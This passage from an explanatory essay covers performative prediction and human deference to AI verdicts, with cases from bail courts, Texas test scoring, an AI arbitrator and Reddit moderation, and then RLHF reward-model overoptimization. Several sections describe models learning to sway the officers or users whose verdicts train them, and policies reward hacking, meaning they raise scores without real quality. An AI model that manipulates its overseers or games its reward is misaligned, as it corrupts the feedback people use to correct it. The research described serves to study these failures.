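The office can measure only the disagreement in the last column. It sees the 60% that the model predicted and the 61% that officers granted, but not the 70%, and the difference between the two figures it sees is (1 − a) times the true error. High deference therefore slows the correction and makes the error harder to detect. With a = 0.99, the office would measure a disagreement of a tenth of a point and need 69 annual retrainings to halve the error.

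The rules may also keep changing. If the grant rate officers would reach on their own rises by one point every year and a = 0.9, the model's error settles at 10 points, because each retraining closes only a tenth of the gap. The office would measure a steady disagreement of one point.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a more general version of this equation, and one of its results applies to an office that adds each year's labels to its old files. Keeping the old files protected the office when it was training on the model's own verdicts, but it slows the correction of an outdated rule. With 30,000 old files, 10,000 new ones a year and a = 0.9, the 10-point error would still be about 8.7 points after ten years, compared with 3.5 points if the office trained on each year's labels alone.

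Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from successive retrainings. In the example, f goes from 60% to 61% and then to 61.9%. The second step is 0.9 times the first, so a = 0.9, and the office can then find the hidden 70%. The calculation is exact in theory but unreliable in practice, because with 1,000 claims a year, chance alone typically moves the grant rate by about 1.5 points, which is more than either step. The method also requires deference and the officers' own standard to stay constant throughout.

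If the screen shows only "grant" or "refuse" instead of a percentage, much weaker deference can make an error permanent. Suppose officers working alone would grant 40% of some group of claims, and the model wrongly starts at 55%, so the screen shows "grant". This counts as f = 1 in the formula, so with a = 0.2, officers grant 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100%, or 52%. The retrained model predicts 52%, the screen shows "grant" again, and the next year's labels are the same. If the screen had shown "55%", officers would have granted 43%, and the retrained model would have switched to "refuse" after one round.

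### When retraining settles down

Deference is one case of performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the general theory, which allows a model to influence its data in any way. They study when the models converge if an institution keeps retraining on the data that appear under its latest model.

The answer depends on how strongly the data react to the model and on the shape of the loss:

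- ε is the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The researchers measure the movement by the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters, so a small change in the data can't move them far.

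Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single model if

ε × β / γ < 1

and that each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by this number or less. In the deference example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is a, so the condition is simply a < 1. Officers have to keep some of their own judgment, and any amount will do if the office can wait.

If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, Kehrenberg and colleagues note, convergence isn't guaranteed, and Perdomo and colleagues give cases in which retraining alternates between two models forever. The loss of a large neural network doesn't generally have the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover most modern verdict models.

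Hardt is more optimistic about strong influence. If the outcome depends even slightly on something the model doesn't affect, suitably adjusted retraining will find it. In Hardt's example, a click is 90% due to a platform's ranking and 10% due to the item's quality, and retraining eventually settles on quality. In general, this recovers the ranking of the items but not their absolute numbers. That may be enough for a video platform, but a claims office with a cut-off at 50% needs the numbers too, because a model could rank every claim correctly and still put thousands on the wrong side of the cut-off.

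### Would the model learn to make its verdicts come true?

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the best model" when using a model changes the data. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that appear when that model is in use, so retraining returns it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data it would produce, and it can be very different from a stable model.

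Suppose a = 0.8 and officers working alone would grant half of a group of claims, so h = 0.5. A grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the loss is the average squared difference between the verdict and f.

| Model's answer (f) | Share that officers then grant | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

An answer of 0.5 is honest, since officers do then grant half of the claims, but every verdict lands half a unit away from it. An answer of 0 pulls nine officers in ten to "refuse" and is exactly right about those nine. For any answer, the expected squared error works out as

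0.25 + (1 − 2a) × (f − 0.5)²

The honest answer has the lowest error when a is below 0.5 and the highest error when a is above 0.5.

Plain retraining nevertheless ends at 0.5. If the model starts at 0, officers grant 10% of the claims, and the retrained model answers 0.10. Officers then grant 18%, the next model answers 0.18, and so on up to 50%. Each retraining fits the model to last year's verdicts without accounting for how a different answer would have changed them, so it doesn't reward the model for influencing verdicts.

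An office can introduce that comparison without meaning to. Suppose it tries two versions of the model in different regions for a year and keeps the one that ends up closer to the officers' verdicts. The version that answers 0.5 scores 0.25 and the version that answers 0 scores 0.10, so the office keeps the second. The trial has then selected a model that sways officers, though nobody set out to build one. The same could happen if the office used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, and rewarded it whenever an officer confirmed the model's answer.

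*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes this danger in systems that recommend content. If developers judge such a system by how well it predicts clicks, it can score well by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it weren't there. It warns that a change to the algorithm or the training regime can reveal the incentive, and the office's regional trial is such a change.

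In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", people at a company argue about the powerful prediction machine it has built. They worry that a machine trained only to be accurate might bring about the events it predicts. The machine learns by something close to gradient descent, the method of small corrections described earlier for the claims model. If each correction treats the recorded outcome as fixed, training doesn't favour predictions for their effects on outcomes. But the machine can still settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, and there may be more than one.

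*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three different forecasts would each be accurate once published. A newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, a forecast of 10% produces a 10% chance of a run, 60% produces 60%, and 90% produces 90%. Repeated retraining that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while retraining that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%, so the bank's risk of a run depends on the first forecast, even though either result would pass an accuracy check.

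Oesterheld and colleagues mainly study proper scoring rules, such as squared error, which pay a forecaster so that she expects to earn the most by reporting her real belief. The classical theory assumes that forecasts don't affect what they forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues drop it. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast where the forecaster can earn more by reporting something else. Under fairly mild conditions this is the normal case, and the honest forecast earns the most only by coincidence.

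Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion about forecasters who manipulate the world for a better score, and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive within that paper's model. Oesterheld and colleagues also find a solution for questions with two answers, such as grant or refuse. For any limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rule keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. But the rules they use can penalize an error near two thirds vastly more than the same error near one half, so a model trained this way might be inaccurate on many claims. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can keep forecasts this close to honest when there are three or more possible answers, as in exam marking.

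They recommend going back to procedures like plain retraining, which hold the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast. This makes the forecasts honest in their sense, and training no longer chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts to get a better score. The office could follow the same principle by not choosing between versions of its model based on verdicts those versions influenced.

An honest forecast in this sense can still do harm. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe an employment service that predicts who will become long-term unemployed and then withholds training from those people because they seem unlikely to benefit. Many do stay out of work, so the model's accuracy remains high, but its predictions helped cause that outcome. They argue that such models should predict what would happen under each possible decision. The equivalent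 for the claims office is to predict the verdict an officer would have given without seeing the model's answer. Labels from officers who have seen the answer don't record that verdict.

### How much do people defer?

How serious the problem is depends on *a*, and the best measurements of it come from American bail courts. The tools used there predict defendants' conduct, not the judge's verdict, so these studies measure how judges react to advice but can't show what happens when a verdict model learns from those reactions.

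*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in a random selection of cases. In the 1,891 cases available at the time, the judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation (standard error 2.0 points).

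The judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30% of cases. If deference removes a share *a* of the disagreements, a drop of 5.6 points from about 30% puts *a* near 0.2, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 0.3. Showing a percentage to officers who defer this much would do little damage, because retraining would remove four fifths of the error each year. But an *a* of 0.2 was enough to lock in a wrong answer when the screen showed only "grant" or "refuse", and the Wisconsin tool gave the judge that kind of recommendation.

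Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. Deferring completely wouldn't have improved them either, since following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. By contrast, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. How much a judge should defer depends on the tool and on the judge.

A study of Kentucky suggests that judges may defer to advice for a reason unrelated to its quality. In June 2011, a new law there began to recommend release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level over the telephone, and the formula behind it did not change. Albright used about 131,000 cases from before and after the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. For defendants near the cut-off, the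 recommendation alone raised the rate of release without money bail by 30% to 40%.

Judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk", so the effort involved is unlikely to explain the effect. Albright attributes it to judges' concern about blame. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who released them against the recommendation takes the blame alone, while a judge who followed it can blame the legislature. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

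If it is right, a depends partly on how the office treats its staff. An officer may be sure that the model is wrong about a claim and still confirm its answer, because her manager asks for a written explanation only when she changes an answer. Her label then records the answer that was safest for her to sign. The office could lower a without changing the model by asking officers for a short reason whether they confirm or change its answer.

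The online workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* saw suggested labels, which are closer to what a claims officer would see than a forecast of someone's conduct is. The workers had less training and less at stake than a judge, and the questions were subjective. Officers deciding clear claims under written rules might be less swayed by the suggestions. On borderline claims, where the office most needs their judgment, their situation would be more like the workers'.

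### When officers stop deciding alone

The deference model treats h, the rate at which officers would grant claims on their own, as fixed. But officers who only confirm or change the model's answers get little practice at reaching a verdict from the file. Their own standard may weaken or drift towards the model's.

Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on colonoscopy video. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.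 The doctors also had more to do than an officer clicking "confirm", because the system marks growths but leaves the verdict to them.

Drift would also undermine the obvious check on deference, which is to turn off the screen and test the officers. In the earlier example, officers would grant the claims 70% of the time and the model puts them at 60%. With a = 0.9, the model closes a tenth of the gap each year by retraining. If exposure to the model's answer also moves the officers' own standard a tenth of the way towards it each year, the two will meet at 65%. A test at that point would find perfect agreement with the model, even though half of the original error remained. The office could discover this only by comparing its officers with people who haven't worked with the model, or with verdicts the officers gave before it arrived.

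### Claimants who know the model

The people being judged can change the data too. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a game in which a bank announces its model and each applicant then changes the details in her application if a better score is worth the effort. The changes don't affect her chance of repaying the loan. They prove that repeated retraining ends close to the best model the bank could have chosen, if applicants' reactions are mild enough to meet the condition for convergence. They also ran simulations that used real credit records but generated the applicants' reactions with a formula.

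Reactions are stronger when a cut-off turns a model's score into a decision. Suppose that 1,000 claimants a year write "I cannot stand for ten minutes" because it is true, and officers who check the claims independently grant 800 of them. The model learns to grant claims with this phrase. An advice website publishes it, and the next year another 2,000 people use it, but officers would grant only 600 of their claims. Officers would now grant 1,400 of the 3,000 claims with the phrase, or 47%, so a model that relied on the phrase alone would refuse them all after retraining. The website then advises against using the phrase, only claimants like the original 1,000 still write it, and the officers' rate returns to 80%. The next model grants these claims, and the cycle starts again.

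*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps like these are common wherever decision-makers apply a cut-off to a prediction. It gives an example in which no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In the claims office, most of the people who lose in the bad years described their condition truthfully and never saw the website.

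The cycle depends on officers who find out whether a claimant can actually stand. A bank doesn't need anyone to do this, because a flattering application can't change whether the loan gets repaid. An officer's verdict is easier to influence. Suppose the phrase raises the model's answer from 40% to 70% for claims that officers working alone would grant 40% of the time. With a = 0.9, officers who see the new answer grant 67%. The office then trains its next model on labels in which the phrase appears to be a good sign.

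## What has happened where such models already decide?

The Texas Education Agency has avoided two of the claims office's mistakes. Computers now give most of the marks for written answers in its state school tests, but in spring 2024 people also marked more than 900,000 randomly chosen answers without seeing the computer's score. The agency therefore still gets fresh labels from people who could not defer to the computer. It has still faced a lawsuit, tens of thousands of requests for rescoring, and a long argument about students who got zero for their essays.

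### Marking the Texas tests

Students take the tests, called the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), from third grade, at about age eight, into high school. A redesign in 2023 gave the tests six to seven times as many questions with written answers, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The agency estimates that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

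Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has marked every answer written in English, while people still mark all the Spanish tests. To develop the engine, the agency collected 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The engine predicts the mark a human scorer would give, using features of meaning and features such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety.

Reports differ on how many scorers the engine replaced. The Texas Tribune reported that the number of temporary scorers fell from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. In May 2026, The Austin Chronicle reported a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000.

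The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* is the most detailed account of the system and covers 9.7 million answers to 24 questions on the reading tests. People scored 28% of these answers, and their scores replaced the engine's.

| Why a person scored the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
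| The answer was unusual, for example in its vocabulary | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| No person scored it | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

Only the random draw can be used to estimate how often the engine disagrees with human scorers overall. The low-confidence answers are selected because they are likely to be hard to score, so the engine does worse on them than on the rest.

A few days after testing ended, the engine's developer, Cambium Assessment, retrained it on human scores from the random draw of that year's answers and used the new version to score every answer again. The engine was therefore never trained on its own scores.

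But the answers the engine learned from were less random than the sample they came from, because Cambium could use only the scores that had come back in time. Those covered 29% of the sampled short answers and 17% of the sampled essays. Most were for answers on which two human readers had agreed, perhaps because an expert has to settle the larger disagreements, which takes longer. The engine therefore got few examples of answers that people find hard to mark.

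### How closely the engine matches people

On short answers in the random draw, two human readers gave the same mark 84.8% of the time on average, and the engine matched the final human mark 87.1% of the time. Essays, which get up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for conventions such as grammar, are harder to score. The engine matched the human score exactly on 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the grade and the part being scored, and was off by at least two points on 7% to 13%.

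The agency sets no target for exact agreement on these essay scores. It uses quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the engine's misses with those that would arise by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between engine and human) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The target is 0.70, and the engine's essay scores reached 0.81 to 0.92. Because the differences between scores are squared, a miss of four points counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one. That is reasonable for judging the engine as a whole, but a student who is one point short of passing is harmed as much by a small miss as by a large one.

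The agency reports that every question met its criteria on the full random sample, but that sample included the answers used to retrain the engine, so it isn't an independent test. One tenth-grade question failed on the answers that Cambium had held back from retraining. The engine matched the human mark on 77.0% of them, while two human readers agreed on 84.1%, and the agency allows a gap of at most 5.25 points. The same question passed on the full sample, where the engine matched the human mark 79.5% of the time. The held-back set had only 1,919 answers, so chance may explain part of the difference.

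The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if an engine doesn't reproduce human scoring well enough, then has the engine reprogrammed and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership, told the paper that he worries about monitoring over the long run, because people stop checking.

### The zeros

After the first round of computer marking, schools noticed a jump in students scoring zero for their writing. The agency pointed to other causes, including the many students retaking the exam. Complaints continued in spring 2024. The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* (2024) quoted a claim that 36% of students statewide, and 48% of fifth graders, had received a zero on the essay. The same speaker also put the share at one student in six, which seems inconsistent with the 36% figure. The Dallas superintendent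 told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students there had scored zero, depending on the grade.

The engine automatically gives a zero to any essay of eight words or fewer, and to any essay in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or the instructions. It doesn't send these essays to a person. Together with blank pages, refusals and a few other categories, they made up about 10% of essays in spring 2024, or roughly 320,000. In fifth grade, all these categories made up about 7% of essays, so they can't account for most of a 48% rate of zeros.

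A complete essay can also earn zero under the scoring rules. An essay with a main idea but no introduction or conclusion and little organization can get zero for ideas, and the rules then require a zero for conventions too, however good the spelling is.

The random draw is the best evidence of whether the engine scored more harshly than people. The sampled fifth-grade essays averaged 3.00 points out of 10 from human scorers and 3.08 from the engine. Across the eight grades, the engine's average was higher in four and lower in four, and the largest gap was 0.21 points. The number of zeros could still differ when averages are similar, but these figures make general harshness by the engine an unlikely explanation. The scoring rules and the students' writing are more likely causes.

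The comparison leaves out the automatic zeros. The agency excludes them from the random draw, so they get a human score only if somebody asks for one. Most human readers would probably give an eight-word essay zero as well. They might disagree more often with a zero for a third grader who copied most of an answer from the passage and added a sentence of her own. In third grade, nearly 16% of essays received automatic zeros.

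The argument resumed in June 2026, when Cave (2026) pointed out in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* that about half of third graders had scored zero on the essay and none had scored 9 or 10. Cave, who writes for a teachers' association, questioned the prompt and the scoring rules as well as the computer scoring. The 2024 comparison can't settle this, because the prompt and the engine's training data change every year.

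### Rescoring on request

A school district or parent can ask for a person to rescore an answer. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reports that the agency never lowers a score on review and charges $50 if the score stays the same. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, or about one for every five requests.

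The agency stresses that corrections are rare, affecting less than 0.5% of written answers on the 2026 reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). Like the claims office's count of successful appeals, this figure is low partly because most people never ask for a review, and it can't include scores that were too high.

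The districts' figures also need careful interpretation. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. But on each part of the essay, human scorers and the engine gave different scores 39% to 51% of the time in 2024. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, a new reader would raise about 20% to 25% of the scores even in a random selection, and districts choose the tests they think are most likely to go up.

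Ordinary disagreement poorly explains the third-grade results. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests that year, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on the 10-point scale. In the 2024 sample, the engine differed from the human score by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays for each part. Selecting low-scoring essays would produce more increases, but increases this large suggest that something went wrong with the original scoring of that question.

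People, not the computer, had given the original score in 42% of the 2026 corrections. If people marked about 28% of answers that year, as in 2024, then a human-scored answer was nearly twice as likely as a computer-scored one to have its score raised on review. The engine sends people the borderline answers, so this doesn't mean that people mark less accurately. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had received extra credit after experts reviewed brief typed answers, such as "ferst" for "first", that the engine had not scored.

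In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued the state over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that rescoring can show whether a person and the computer agree, but not necessarily which of them is right. This is correct about any single changed score, because there is no independent standard for checking an essay mark. Many four-point increases on one question are still a good reason to investigate how it was scored.

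A small correction can change whether a student passes. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 tests submitted for rescoring came back higher, and seven students went from failing to passing. Schools' ratings also depend on the scores. After rescoring, 38 schools in Arlington received higher scores, and some schools' ratings rose from F to D.

The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that since December 2025 it has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level. People do the rescoring. Automatic rescoring becomes a legal requirement in the 2027–28 school year, when a new test replaces STAAR, according to the agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The rule helps harshly marked students whose parents wouldn't risk $50 on a rescore. But it doesn't cover students who have just reached a level, so those who passed because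 of a generous mark keep the pass.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association released an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The system was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined with experts' help, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

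Despite its name, the system only drafts awards. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarizes each party's submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record.
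4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and issues the final award.

The parties can catch a misread invoice in the summary, but they never see the draft, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake in its reasoning before the award takes effect. Because the arbitrator signs the award, it doesn't depend on whether a forecast can count as a ruling.

| | Texas reading tests | AI arbitrator |
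|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts used in training | 3,000 scored answers at first, then scores from the current test | More than 1,500 construction awards |
| Who gives the final verdict | The engine for about 72% of answers, people for the rest | A human arbitrator |
| Cases a person sees | About 28% in spring 2024, chosen at random or because the engine flagged them | All |
| Does the person see the model's answer first? | No | Yes |
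| What is known about errors | Agreement with human scorers on a random sample, excluding automatic zeros | No published outcome data |

The association has a person review every case, but Texas learns more from the cases its scorers see. Suppose the association's system drafts an award of $40,000, and the arbitrator would have awarded $60,000 had she read only the file. If she gives the draft 90% of the weight and her own judgment 10%, she awards $42,000, and the record shows only that a human corrected the draft.

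Nobody outside the association can tell how strong this effect is, because there are no published figures on how often or how much arbitrators change a draft, or on how the awards compare with those that arbitrators write unaided. The association reports that cases in early tests were 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but those figures don't measure whether the awards were right. Some of the saving probably comes from arbitrators spending less time on each file, which would leave them less able to disagree with the draft. The association could measure deference by asking arbitrators, in some cases, to record their own decision before they open the draft.

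Past awards may also leak the verdict, as the employment judgments did, because arbitrators write them after deciding who should win. A fair test would give the system the original submissions from old cases and compare its drafts with the awards. The association plans to extend the system to other kinds of dispute and would need to repeat the test for each.

### Comments that moderators had approved

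Online moderation showed early on that models can be trained on the wrong human verdicts. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, studied comments from 49 communities on Reddit, a discussion website where volunteer moderators can remove a comment or explicitly approve it. Researchers usually couldn't get records of approvals, so they trained models on removed comments and used comments still online as examples of acceptable ones, even though a moderator might never have looked at them.

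Samory could see which comments moderators had approved because these communities had chosen to publish their moderators' logs. The approved comments contained insults, sarcasm, arguments about race and politics, and attacks on the moderators. They resembled removed comments more than unreviewed ones, most of which were plainly harmless. Models trained in the usual way had learned to separate offensive-looking comments from harmless ones, and they would have removed over half of the comments moderators had approved.

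Samory tested these models on old records, so the result isn't an error rate for any working platform. Some of the recorded decisions were also made by software, through 438 accounts identified as bots. The study left out comments where moderators had taken conflicting actions, including those where a person overruled a bot. Those reversals would have been especially useful for finding the bots' mistakes.

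The claims office would make the same error if it labelled every unappealed refusal as correct. Most of those files, like most Reddit comments, would never have had a human verdict.

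## How do the same problems affect reward models?

A reward model predicts what human raters would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. During training, a chatbot writes many thousands of answers, and its developers keep adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the chatbot will learn to write more answers of that kind. This differs from essay scoring in Texas, where a student writes a test essay once and the scoring engine marks it without changing how she writes.

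### From comparisons to scores

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, applied it to large neural networks that played video games and controlled simulated robots. For a chatbot, it usually works like this:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. This is the starting policy.
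2. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People do this for thousands of prompts.
3. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score.
4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

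A person's choice between two answers isn't a score, so step 3 needs a way to connect them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers:

P(the person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, as with chess ratings, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. As with the claims model, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. If A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when she picks B.

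The method is appealing because it needs little human time. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, without anyone writing a scoring formula for backflips. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model judged the rest.

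### Picking the best of 100 answers

Reinforcement learning is one way to use a reward model. A simpler way, called best-of-n, is to have the policy generate n answers and keep the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same spread. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores on average about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

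Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a gain is real:

true gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Both variances are 1 here, so half of the gain, about 1.8, is real. The reward model is unbiased, so its errors on all 100 answers average out to about zero. But an answer scores higher both when it is better and when the reward model overrates it, so the top-scoring answer is usually both good and overrated. A developer who trusted the score would report twice the true improvement.

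Even so, picking from more answers keeps helping, and the top-scoring answer of 10,000 has a true gain of about 2.7. True quality falls only if the errors are of a different kind. Suppose one answer in 1,000, good or bad, also contains an odd phrase that earns a huge, undeserved bonus from the reward model. These bonuses vary so much between phrases that the answer with the largest one is always picked.

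| Answers to choose from | True gain with bell-curve errors | True gain with the odd phrases as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

There is only about a 10% chance that any of 100 answers contains such a phrase, but among 10,000 answers at least one almost certainly does. The winning answer is then no better than one picked at random.

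Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the policy it started from. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, true quality can keep rising.

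Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. This is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. A policy can raise its average score a lot by very occasionally writing an answer with an enormous score, while leaving nearly all of its answers unchanged and barely increasing the divergence.

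They also examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed, so heavy-tailed errors may not be the usual cause of trouble. Errors related to quality are a more likely cause, and they can make a policy worse than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the old comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers so long that people would prefer a short one, which Gao and colleagues report seeing in other experiments.

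### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues had already seen a reward model fail in this way in 2017. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one test they collected all of them at the beginning. A computer labeled the comparisons, always marking the clip with the higher real game score as better, so human mistakes did not contribute to the failure.

In Pong, a simple tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy encountered different situations as it learned, so a reward model trained on early play captured only part of the real goal. Clips of a beginner probably show many lost points and few won by good play. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not only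 before it.

The claims office's model was given new kinds of cases when a factory closed. A reward model gets them because the policy's outputs change as it learns from the reward model's scores, so the shift happens even if nothing else changes.

### How far can a policy go?

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimised harder against a reward model. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and evaluated the results with the gold model.

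Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold model's scores followed two curves:

- best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The small model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000.

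Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

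More labels raise the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best true gain a policy can reach with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K. Leaving out constants, it is

true gain ≈ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no benefit and may do harm. Under this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the best possible gain by only about 41%.

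Tests of the rule used 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. For the smallest reward model tested, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both imply sharply diminishing returns. The theory assumes developers choose which answers to compare without knowing how good the answers are, and it doesn't cover developers who choose new comparisons as the policy changes.

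### How reward models go out of date

A reward model that scores well on old comparisons may no longer be useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models that were accurate on other systems' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own trained it poorly. They also tended to cause reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing what its developers want.

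*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes, even if it was trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers. A reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere will fit them best on the answers it was trained on, and the policy soon writes different answers.

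Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives each pair a weight:

weight = (chance of A now × chance of B now) / (chance of A at the start × chance of B at the start)

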